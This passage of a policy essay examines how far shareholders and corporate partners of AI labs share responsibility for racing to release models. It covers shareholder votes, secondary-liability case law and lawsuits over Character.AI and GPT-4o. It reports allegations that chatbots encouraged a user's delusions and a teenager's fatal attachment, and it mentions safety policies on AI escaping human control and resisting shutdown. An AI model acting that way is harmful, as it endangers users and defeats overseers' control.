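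| Report on water use in developing AI | Inspire Investing | Sustainability reports cover it | 1.5% | 4% |
| One vote per share | NorthStar and Mercy Investments | The share structure gives the company flexibility | 31.1% | 79% |

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, probably decided the vote on equal voting rights, but not the votes on AI, because most of the other shareholders' votes also went against the AI proposals. Page and Brin are therefore not solely to blame for the failure of those proposals, though outside shareholders may vote less carefully when they know they can't win.

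Amazon's four shareholder proposals in May 2026 concerned charitable partnerships, climate commitments, the climate impact of its data centres and an independent chair, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy filing summary* (2026). The proposal for an independent chair came from a fund belonging to the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions. The fund's representative argued that Bezos's other businesses might create conflicts of interest, and the proposal's text, published by PRI, cites his new AI company. Shareholders sided with the board, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*. They had also rejected a 2024 proposal for a board committee on AI.

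Microsoft's board opposes all four shareholder proposals for the company's next shareholder meeting, set for 8 December 2026. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) lists their subjects as climate disclosure, human rights checks, data operations in conflict zones and separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive. An order of Catholic nuns and 55 other shareholders filed the human rights proposal. They want Microsoft to assess whether its checks can detect customers, such as armies, that misuse its AI and cloud services. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that the filers own more than $300 million of shares, almost four times as much as last year's group. Their combined stake is still less than one ten-thousandth of Microsoft.

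None of the 2025 and 2026 proposals described here was about whether a company is launching models too fast, or about how OpenAI or Anthropic tests the models that the company pays for. The low votes therefore don't show that shareholders approve of racing. But a large investor could have raised either issue.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to raise the issue. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, has proposed repealing the rule that requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' rights to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that also filed the Alphabet proposal on training data.

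### Does a small shareholder owe anything?

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they paid for their shares but nothing more. If a company causes a disaster and can't pay for the damage, the victims can't claim the shareholders' houses. One reason for the rule is that small shareholders don't run the company. If each were liable for everything it did, hardly anyone could safely save through a pension fund.

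This is a good reason not to make savers pay for the harm, but it doesn't free them of all responsibility. Limited liability also lets them keep the gains from a risky decision while strangers bear part of the loss. Savers who know they benefit from this should at least use whatever influence they have over the company.

Suppose the manager of a block of 400 flats saves money by dumping the rubbish in a river, and each household gets $50 a year back. No single household could stop him, and we wouldn't blame any of them much for the state of the river. But if the residents receive a ballot on the dumping, a resident who knows about the river and throws the ballot away has no good excuse.

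A shareholder's duty depends on whether they know about the harm and receive a ballot. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) tells shareholders that their votes matter "no matter how large or small" their holdings, and encourages them to vote as the board recommends. Someone with a few hundred dollars invested can't be expected to investigate how OpenAI tests its models before disagreeing with the board. People who save through an index fund usually get no ballot.

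### Why voting does more than selling

A shareholder who dislikes what a company does can vote against it or sell the shares. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales favour voting. In "Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value" (2017), they argue that shareholders care about more than money, and that companies should let them vote on broad policies to find out what they want.

"Exit versus Voice" (2022), which they wrote with Eleonora Broccardo, compares the two methods in a mathematical model. Its reasoning can be applied to the earlier example of a chatbot whose early launch earns the company $1 billion and costs outsiders $5 billion. If the company waits, the saver with one 360-millionth of the shares loses about $2.80. Everyone else gains about $4 billion overall, because outsiders avoid $5 billion of harm and the other shareholders give up nearly $1 billion. If her vote decided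 the matter, she would vote to wait even if she valued a stranger's dollar at only a millionth of her own. An owner of 6% would lose $60 million by waiting, but he would still prefer to wait if he valued a stranger's dollar at two cents of his own money.

When ownership is widely spread, a majority that cares only slightly about other people will vote for the better outcome. Selling requires much more of investors. When those who care sell, the price dips and those who don't can buy the shares cheaply. The company reforms only if the fall in its share price costs its owners more than reform would, which usually requires many investors to sell. Each seller also gives up a good investment while barely affecting the price.

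A lower share price hurts most when a company needs to sell new shares to raise money. Microsoft made a profit of $133.7 billion in its last financial year, so it can pay for much of its expansion itself. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in "The Impact of Impact Investing" (2021) that when socially minded investors sell their shares, companies' cost of raising money changes too little to affect what they build. Investors who sell also give up their votes, which leaves decisions to shareholders who care less.

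Selling can still be reasonable for someone who doesn't want to profit from racing, and a large public sale might draw attention to the issue. The case for voting is weaker in practice than in the model, which assumes that shareholders know how much harm the company does and that the company follows the vote. Informed people disagree widely about the danger from AI, boards can usually ignore the vote, and fund managers cast many of the votes.

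### Investors who own the whole market

As James McRitchie argued in his case against Meta, an investor with shares in many companies suffers when one of them damages the others. A fund that owns the whole market, often called a universal owner, can therefore have a selfish reason to oppose racing. Madison Condon's "Externalities and the Common Owner" (2020) uses this argument to explain why large fund managers might press oil companies to cut emissions.

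A fund that owns 6.8% of every listed company would earn $68 million from the chatbot's early launch through its stake in the chatbot maker. If $2 billion of the $5 billion of harm fell on other listed companies, the fund would lose $136 million through its stakes in them. Whatever percentage it owned, it would lose money overall whenever the harm to other listed companies exceeded the chatbot maker's gain. Like the fund with shares in two airlines, it would also gain little when Microsoft took search revenue from Google.

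The court in McRitchie's case wouldn't make directors follow this reasoning, though shareholders can still vote with their whole portfolio in mind. The reasoning also covers only harm that lowers share prices. A universal owner may gain from the race if a model injures people who own no shares, or makes other companies more profitable while exposing the public to danger.

Fund managers also have little to gain from acting on the argument. If a manager charges 0.05% a year and its efforts add $1 billion to its clients' savings, it earns an extra $500,000 a year. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst have argued that index fund managers therefore spend too little on overseeing companies and defer too much to their executives. Managers who press several competitors to slow down also risk a lawsuit. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their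 shares in coal companies to reduce coal output.

### Founders, fund managers and savers

Page and Brin bear the most responsibility of any of these shareholders, because together they can replace Alphabet's board and they took part in Google's response to ChatGPT. They have also kept a voting system that stops other owners from restraining them. On the estimate above, either man could have given the equal-voting proposal a majority by switching sides, so neither can excuse himself by pointing to the other. If Google was wrong to rush Bard, they share the blame with its executives.

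Bezos is considerably less responsible as a shareholder, because he can't decide a vote alone. Most of his influence probably comes from being Amazon's founder and chair, so we should judge him mainly for what he does in those roles.

The fund managers have more power than they tend to use. The more popular human rights proposal at Microsoft would have passed if about 1.15 billion votes, or 15.5% of shares, had switched sides. In "The Specter of the Giant Three" (2019), Bebchuk and Hirst found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. If they cast a similar share at Microsoft and opposed the proposal, they could have passed it by switching their votes. Unlike savers, they also have staff to study proposals and access to directors. They aren't to blame for a launch they knew nothing about, but they are at fault if they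 know the partners are funding a race and never ask how the labs test their models.

A saver whose employer chose her pension fund is hardly to blame. She may not know she owns Microsoft shares, and she can't vote them herself. Some managers now let investors in certain funds choose a voting policy, and if she has that option, she should spend a few minutes choosing one.

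## When does the law hold a backer or supplier liable?

Limited liability protects Microsoft as an owner of OpenAI, just as it protects a saver who owns a few Microsoft shares. But if Microsoft helps OpenAI commit a wrong, a court can make it pay for having helped. Lawyers call this secondary liability. The Supreme Court has considered it in three important cases since 2023, about terrorism, guns and music piracy, and the suppliers won each time. Anyone who sues a lab's partner now has to explain why the partner is different from those suppliers.

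### The burglar's bookkeeper

American courts usually start from section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that section, a person can be liable for harm someone else causes if the two acted on a common plan, or if he gave substantial help and also breached his own duty to the victim. He can also be liable if he knew the other person was breaching a duty and gave "substantial assistance or encouragement", which is what courts normally mean by aiding and abetting.

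The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who had found Welch in his house. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, wasn't there, but for five years she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for his trade in stolen goods. A federal appeals court held her liable for the killing.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023, via Justia), the Supreme Court summarized what the *Halberstam* court required to hold a defendant liable for helping a wrongdoer. The wrongdoer must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in something illegal or wrongful, and must have knowingly given substantial help. To decide whether help was substantial, the *Halberstam* court considered the kind of act, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant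 was present, and the defendant's state of mind and relationship with the wrongdoer.

Hamilton didn't have to know that Welch would kill anyone to be liable, because violence is a foreseeable result of burglary. Similarly, a partner that knowingly helped a lab commit a legal wrong wouldn't escape liability just because it hadn't predicted the particular accident.

### Three wins for suppliers

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a US federal law against helping terrorists, because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they played some role in its activities. But the family lost because liability requires "conscious, voluntary, and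 culpable participation" in another's wrong (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2023). The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and nobody alleged that ISIS had used their platforms to plan the attack.

The Court said that knowledge and help must be weighed together, so a defendant who gave less help must have known more to be liable, and vice versa. It also said that the defendant must have helped with the particular wrong, not just the organisation in general, unless its help was so extensive and deliberate that it assisted everything the organisation did. The family alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS but didn't say how much, and the Court did not count it as substantial help.

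This table applies the *Halberstam* factors to both cases and to an imaginary partner whose lab cuts its safety tests and releases a defective model.

| Factor | Burglar's bookkeeper | Companies in *Taamneh* | Partner that knows about the cut tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Burglary that led to a killing | Terrorist attack | Releasing a defective model that injures someone |
| Amount of help | Modest, but useful to the business | Accounts that anyone could open | Much of the lab's computing power |
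| Presence | Absent | Absent | Absent, unless its staff helped to prepare the launch |
| Relationship | Lived with the burglar | Distant, as with most users | Investor and supplier |
| State of mind | Wanted the burglaries to succeed | Indifferent | Wanted the model to sell, not to injure anyone |
| Duration | Five years | Several years | Several years |

The partner's relationship with the wrongdoer and the amount of help it gave are closer to the bookkeeper's than to Twitter's. It is harder to say which of the two it resembles in its state of mind. If it doesn't know that tests were cut, as is probably usual, the claim fails.

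In *Taamneh*, the Court interpreted one terrorism statute, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the decision was "narrow in important respects", SCOTUSblog reports. But *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, argues that the decision may shape what aiding and abetting means wherever a statute doesn't define it. Some lawyers think the Court went too far. A writer for Lawfare argues that Congress had told courts to follow *Halberstam* and that the justices in effect rewrote the statute.

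In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven gun makers and a distributor, claiming they knew that some dealers supplied drug cartels. A federal law shields gun makers from most such suits, but not if they knowingly break gun-sale laws, for example by helping a dealer break them. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such help. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make obey the law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The Court did not decide whether the chain from factory to cartel was too long for the gun makers to have legally caused the harm.

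A partner could not rely on the word "unaffiliated", because it owns part of the lab, and it does not sell through middlemen. *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a criminal case, shows when a sale can count as helping the buyer break the law. A drug wholesaler sold a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and encouraged him to buy more with discounts for large orders. The Supreme Court upheld the wholesaler's conviction for conspiracy. A partner that knew its lab was cutting tests and offered it cheaper chips for an earlier launch would be in a similar position, although cutting tests, unlike the doctor's morphine sales, may not be illegal.

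The third case concerned Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections used to copy music illegally. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for copying, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. It said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the copying identified in the notices. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

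In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the US Supreme Court majority held that Cox was liable only if it intended its customers to use its service for illegal copying. The record companies could prove that intent by showing that Cox had encouraged the copying or that its service had no other significant use. Knowing about the copying and doing too little to stop it wasn't enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a company was liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but would have kept a narrower version of the old test.

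The test that *Cox* replaced closely resembled Lepora and Goodin's standard for complicity. Under the new test, a data centre would almost never count as tailored to racing, because a careful lab could use the same machines. A claimant would therefore have to show that the partner encouraged the wrong. *Cox* applies only to copyright, but judges in other fields may well follow its reasoning.

### Control and component parts

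Partners do more than rent out machines, so two other kinds of claim might suit them better. One applies to companies that control the wrongdoer. In copyright law, a company can be liable for infringement it didn't intend if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because Cox did not profit directly from the copying. Microsoft seems to profit more directly, through its share of OpenAI's revenue, but this is a copyright rule, and Microsoft would need a right to supervise the conduct that caused the harm.

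Ordinary company law has a stricter test for making shareholders pay a company's debts. In Florida, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the shareholders must have dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used it for a fraud or some other improper purpose, and injured the claimant by doing so. Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, and the British competition authority decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. Neither lab is a sham, so a claim against either backer on this ground would almost certainly fail.

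*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) suggests a more promising approach. The Supreme Court held that a parent company could be directly liable for a polluted chemical plant if it had itself managed the plant's pollution, even though a genuine subsidiary owned the plant. By analogy, if Microsoft's staff had decided through the Deployment Safety Board that a model was ready to release, Microsoft might be directly liable for that decision.

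The other kind of claim treats a supplier as the maker of a component. Under the Florida rule, the maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if the component was sound but the maker substantially helped to integrate it into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker knew of the danger. But designing a component to fit the product isn't enough to make the maker liable. The *Garcia* order contrasts Google's alleged role with that of a company that designed car seats with the car maker Saturn and was not liable on this ground. Servers that work properly aren't defective, so a claimant would need to show that the partner helped to design the lab's product.

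### The claim against Microsoft in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk claimed that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust. He had to show that his gifts to OpenAI had created such a trust, that OpenAI had breached it, and that Microsoft knew of the breach and substantially helped OpenAI commit it. He had given about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had attached no conditions to the money, so there was no trust to breach.

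The help Musk complained of was Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had made OpenAI drop its cap on profits, the Daily Journal reports. The limits on Microsoft's own returns lasted until October 2025. An investment of $10 billion is substantial help by any standard, so Microsoft's knowledge was harder to prove. Musk's best evidence included a March 2018 message in which Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew about its commercial plans. It also included Microsoft executives' discussion of Musk's 2020 complaint that the company had "captured" OpenAI. These exchanges show that Microsoft knew donors might object, but not that it knew OpenAI was breaking a legal promise.

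The jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, because it found that Musk had brought his main claims too late (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The nine jurors reached that finding unanimously on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). She had earlier refused to dismiss the case over timing, because Musk's version of events would have put his claims within the three-year limit.

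Musk lost because he had known about OpenAI's conduct for too long before he filed the federal suit in August 2024, even though Microsoft's alleged help was less than two years old at that point. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft said it welcomed the decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely". Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, but no source found so far reports a decision by a higher court.

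Musk had asked for as much as $150 billion, or up to $180 billion by another account, from OpenAI and Microsoft, to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Even a complete victory would have done little to establish liability for racing, because he alleged that a charity had been turned into a business, and a lab could do that while testing its models thoroughly.

### Google and Character.AI

The court order most useful to people who want to sue an AI developer's partner came from a case against Character Technologies, a smaller company. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became deeply attached to one of these chatbots and killed himself in February 2024.

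Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. According to Garcia, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021 for safety reasons but encouraged the pair to keep working on it. They left that November and started Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud services and chips, and received a note it could convert into shares. In August 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehired both founders. The 2023 deal in particular resembles the deals that gave OpenAI and Anthropic computing power in exchange for equity.

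In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model was first built at Google and that the product could not have existed without Google's chips. The judge found that if this was true, Google could be liable as a component maker. She also let the aiding claim continue. That claim required actual knowledge, and Google's own researchers had described dangers in LaMDA. Unlike Twitter's accounts, Google's services were not open to everyone, and Google had adapted them to Character Technologies' needs.

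At this stage a judge must assume that the facts the claimant alleges are true, so the order decided only which claims Garcia could try to prove. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component part of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, and no jury heard the evidence.

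The order would be more helpful to someone suing Microsoft or Amazon if it had relied on chips alone, but Garcia also alleged that Google had supplied the original model and knew its faults from its own research. Amazon did not invent Claude, so the allegation about supplying the model would not fit it. Microsoft, though, had used GPT-4 in its own products and reviewed OpenAI's models jointly with the lab, so it could have learned about faults that an ordinary cloud company would never see.

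### The suits over GPT-4o

Two lawsuits come closer to alleging that backers made a lab hurry. Both concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and no court has found their allegations to be true.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They alleged that OpenAI had chosen to "cut short" proper testing of ChatGPT, Fox News reports. They also sued unnamed investors, accusing them of pressing OpenAI to release GPT-4o sooner while knowing this meant less testing. Claimants often sue people they can't yet name and hope that the other side's documents will identify them. But because the family named no investors, we can't learn from their suspicions what any particular investor did.

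In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and 20 unnamed employees and investors. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed Adams, who was 83, and then taken his own life. The estate says ChatGPT encouraged his delusions about her. Like someone in a third car hit by two road racers, Adams had not agreed to take the risk. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) describes the suit as the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party.

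The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", according to Fortune (2025). This is a much stronger kind of claim than one based on Microsoft's funding. The estate is alleging that Microsoft knew of the fault in a specific release and took part in the decision, which is roughly what *Taamneh* requires. If the approval came through the Deployment Safety Board, there should be records of what Microsoft's members knew. No source found so far shows those records or reports a ruling on whether the claim can go ahead.

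### What the law adds to the moral question

Lepora and Goodin would blame a partner that should have known its lab was racing, but the Florida court would not hold that partner liable for aiding and abetting if it was only negligent, or even reckless, in not knowing. Like Gardner, the law also requires that a principal has actually committed the wrong before anyone else can be an accomplice to it. Racing may wrong everyone it endangers, but courts rarely award damages to people who were merely put at risk. If a lab cuts its tests and nothing goes wrong, its partner is usually not liable.

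It can also be hard to prove that cutting the tests caused an injury. Suppose there was a 70% chance that six more weeks of testing would have found a model's fault, and a 70% chance that the lab would then have fixed it. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that the extra weeks would have prevented the injury is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A jury that combined the two would therefore find that the cut probably made no difference, even though a partner that knew about the cut would be just as reckless if the chance were 51%.

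Claimants also struggle to get evidence, because the companies they are suing hold most of it. They usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can demand internal messages, and Mexico and the family in *Taamneh* never got that far. Microsoft's messages became public because Musk's suit did.

A partner that wins in court may have won because the claimant sued too late or couldn't get the documents. These are good reasons not to make a company pay, since faded memories are unreliable and people should be able to treat old disputes as settled. But they don't make the company's conduct any better. A landlord who ignored a gas leak has still behaved badly if his tenant misses the deadline to sue.

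### Would wider liability frighten off useful suppliers?

Courts have deliberately kept secondary liability narrow. In *Taamneh* the justices warned that the family's theory would make any communications provider liable if it knew that wrongdoers were using its service and failed to stop them. According to Mayer Brown, claimants had already sued banks, drug companies and contractors for aiding terrorism. Tomaszewski notes that the decision also somewhat reassured charities that deliver aid where terrorist groups operate.

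Their concern is reasonable. Suppose a cloud company could earn $1 million by renting servers to a small AI firm whose product would be worth $50 million to the public but would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 million, so the public is much better off if the deal goes ahead. But if the cloud company had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $1 million and would refuse the deal.

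This argument is much weaker for a partner. A company that expects to earn billions from a lab won't abandon it over an expected cost of a few million dollars, and it can afford to check how the lab tests its models. A court could hold a partner liable for knowingly helping with a reckless release while creating little risk of liability for cloud companies that serve all customers alike. The *Garcia* order already treats customised help differently from services open to the public.

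A different drawback of the present rules is that they can penalise a partner for being careful. If Microsoft asks for a lab's test results, it gains the knowledge that a claimant would need to prove. If it gets the right to delay a launch, it gains some control. Google's researchers studied LaMDA's dangers, as a responsible company should want, and Garcia used their work as evidence against Google. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a partner that never asks is safer in court than one that asks and then does too little.

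A 1998 copyright statute protected internet providers from some claims if they adopted and applied a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. After *Cox*, providers have less need for that protection. Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy* describes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's worry that they can now escape liability even if they make no effort to police their customers. Congress could similarly protect the labs' partners if they check how a lab tests its models and act on what they find. But the protection would be worth little unless partners that never checked faced a real risk of losing in court.

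## What could the partners have done instead?

The partners deserve blame only if they had a reasonable alternative. They had at least five to consider, and their directors' duties to shareholders would rarely have prevented them from choosing one.

### Delaying their own products

Each partner controls its own launches. Microsoft could have held back Bing Chat for three months to review the complaints from India without anyone's permission. Microsoft valued one percentage point of the search market at $2 billion a year, so if it expected to gain one point, the delay would have cost it about $500 million in revenue, which it could easily afford.

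Delaying the Bing chatbot would have protected its first users, but it would have done less to slow the race, because Google had already declared its code red and OpenAI was about to release GPT-4 itself.

Microsoft has a procedure that could hold a product back. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central process for checking, before release, that staff have dealt with a product's risks.

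### Paying for testing instead of sales

Some of Google's money for Anthropic depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and Google could have tied that money to safety work instead. Microsoft could have done the same in 2022, when, according to Altman, it set OpenAI a sales target. An investor has the most power to set such terms just before a deal, when the lab still needs the money.

If Google paid only when a new Claude model passed a safety test, Anthropic would have a reason to choose an easy test. Google would do better to pay once an outside evaluator had finished the agreed tests, whatever the results. Anthropic could still launch a model that did badly, but it would have no financial reason to skip the tests.

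A partner could also extend the deadline. In the earlier example, six more months of safety testing would have used up the lab's money before its new model made any sales. The hyperscaler could have promised to support the lab for another six months if an independent evaluator agreed that the model needed the tests. That would have cost the hyperscaler $1.75 billion at its existing rate of $3.5 billion a year, and it could have asked for more shares in return. The lab would still have lost some sales by waiting, but it would no longer have risked its next model.

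The partner's main risk is that another investor will offer the same money without conditions, which was much more likely in 2026 than in 2019.

### Writing independent testing into the supply contract

A supplier gets another chance to set terms each time a lab wants more computing. The supplier could require the lab to give outside evaluators enough time to test each major model properly before release.

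Microsoft already accepts this practice for its own models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the company brings in qualified outsiders to evaluate models that may be dangerous. Experts independent of the team that built the model decide when to involve these outsiders.

The evaluators' fees would be tiny compared with the price of the computing. Some models would also come out later, which would cost more because it would delay both the partner's revenue and the lab's. In return, someone who gains nothing from the launch would have a chance to find faults before the public did.

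The contract would also need a penalty that the partner was willing to impose. The partner would probably never shut down a lab's computers over a missed test, because doing so would lose revenue and cut off the lab's customers. A threat to withhold new chips or a discount until the evaluators had finished would be more credible.

### Standing by a lab's board

Only Microsoft is known to have faced this choice. In November 2023 it could have promised to keep supplying OpenAI under any chief executive the board chose, and offered jobs only to people who had already resigned. Nadella came close to making the promise on the first day. But limiting the job offer would have risked losing many of OpenAI's staff to Google or xAI, and with them much of the value of a $13 billion investment. We shouldn't blame Microsoft heavily for refusing to take all of that risk for a board that wouldn't explain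 itself.

When Altman asked for names for the new board, Microsoft's executives could have suggested someone who knew about AI safety. Microsoft would have lost nothing by doing so. Altman might have rejected the suggestion, but he would at least have had to consider it.

In case a similar dispute arises at Anthropic, Amazon and Google could each announce now that they won't offer jobs to the lab's whole staff while its board is deciding who should run it. This would give the board time, though it would also weaken the bargaining position of employees who had a good reason to leave.

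### Refusing to fund

Each partner could have declined to invest, though this would have achieved less once other funders were available. By January 2023, declining would also have looked very expensive to Microsoft, whose board had seen a projected return of $92 billion. But a company can't call that sacrifice unreasonable just because the profit would have been enormous.

The better objection to refusing to fund a lab is that the company loses its influence over it, which is a good reason to try setting conditions first. But a partner still has to be willing to refuse, because a lab has little reason to accept conditions from an investor it knows will pay anyway.

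### The partners' safety policies

All three partners have published policies on the dangers of frontier models. These policies set thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon.

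Microsoft based its policy on commitments that it and fifteen other labs made in May 2024. The policy covers five kinds of AI ability, including helping people build weapons and escaping human control. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't reduce enough.

That promise is valuable, but competition could weaken it. When Microsoft assesses a model, it considers how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This is sensible, since withholding a model does little good if everyone has a similar one, but it means each rival's launch can make Microsoft's next model look safer to release.

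The larger gap, when judging Microsoft as a partner, is that the policy mainly covers Microsoft's own models. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft substantially retrains it, using more than a third as much computing as the original took. Microsoft could therefore sell a new OpenAI model unchanged without having to run these tests, although its broader AI rules would still apply.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* similarly covers risks from the models Amazon develops. In a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Amazon explains how it applies the framework to its Nova models. Both companies have therefore accepted that someone should test a frontier model for severe dangers before release, and they could ask the labs they fund to ensure this testing is done.

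### How they answered the calls to slow down

In July 2026 an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the industry to slow down. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.

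The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was among those who backed calls for a slower pace. On 13 September Nadella wrote that he welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right", where alignment means making AI do what people intend. He also supported embedded evaluators and wanted the industry to make this "more than just talk". In 2023, by contrast, he had talked about making Google dance. But his September post also called for spreading AI's benefits faster, and NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...': Satya Nadella Joins AI Slowdown Debate* notes that he was not asking for a halt to the race.

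The next day Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its MAI models. Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that the models must let people interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must not expand their own goals. Microsoft says it is willing to give up some of the models' generality and independence to keep them under control. This is a real concession, because it may lose customers to less cautious rivals if it does so. But Nadella said the code was for Microsoft's own models, so it doesn't cover most of what the company has helped fund.

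On 29 September President Trump announced a one-page accord on "super intelligence". It asks companies that develop and deploy frontier models to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among the six signatories, along with Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the meeting, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign.

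We shouldn't conclude that the two companies opposed these controls. Nadella had supported outside evaluators only two weeks earlier, and signing would have committed Microsoft to very little. The accord is voluntary, and *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that it sets no penalties or timeline.

Microsoft and Amazon can still make the accord more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to outside audits, so their partners could write those audits into the next supply contracts. The only change for the labs would be that they could no longer drop the promise when it became inconvenient.

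### What large companies admit about racing

The partners could also be more open about the danger. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge the risks of AI. It covered the 100 most valuable listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers used a language model to search 539 documents, such as annual reports and AI policies, for passages that acknowledged any of 24 risks, and human reviewers then checked the results for each company.

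The researchers compared their findings with ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for which 272 experts judged the same risks over three rounds. One was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts put the chance that this would cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 at 53% if nobody took further precautions, and only one risk scored higher.

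The experts also rated how responsible different kinds of companies are for dealing with each risk, from 1 to 5. These are the results for competitive dynamics:

| Company's role | Responsibility | Companies in the top 100 that acknowledge the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Develops general-purpose AI | 4.8 | 0 of 13 |
| Uses AI in its products or operations | 3.8 | 0 of 96 |
| Develops specialised AI | 3.7 | 0 of 53 |
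| Provides infrastructure for AI | 3.1 | 0 of 25 |

The score of 3.1 suggests that suppliers have a moderate responsibility, well below that of the developers. But it probably understates the partners' share, because the experts rated infrastructure providers in general, including chip makers with no stake in any lab. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet also develop general-purpose models, so the developers' score of 4.8 applies to them too. Neither score measures blame, because the experts were asked to consider a company's ability to help, its duty to help and its part in causing the harm.

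A company's silence doesn't prove that it ignores the problem. The researchers couldn't see what companies did internally, and they collected most of the documents by February 2026, long before Nadella's post. A company may also stay silent for fear that a claimant will quote an admission in court. Still, 13 of the 25 infrastructure providers acknowledged that people could use AI for weapons or cyberattacks, so many of them were willing to discuss alarming risks in public.

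The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Some companies in the sample also fund the MIT group behind it. Saeri and colleagues say that none of these funders influenced the results, and a funder in the sample is unlikely to have wanted this result.

### Would safety terms give the partners too much power?

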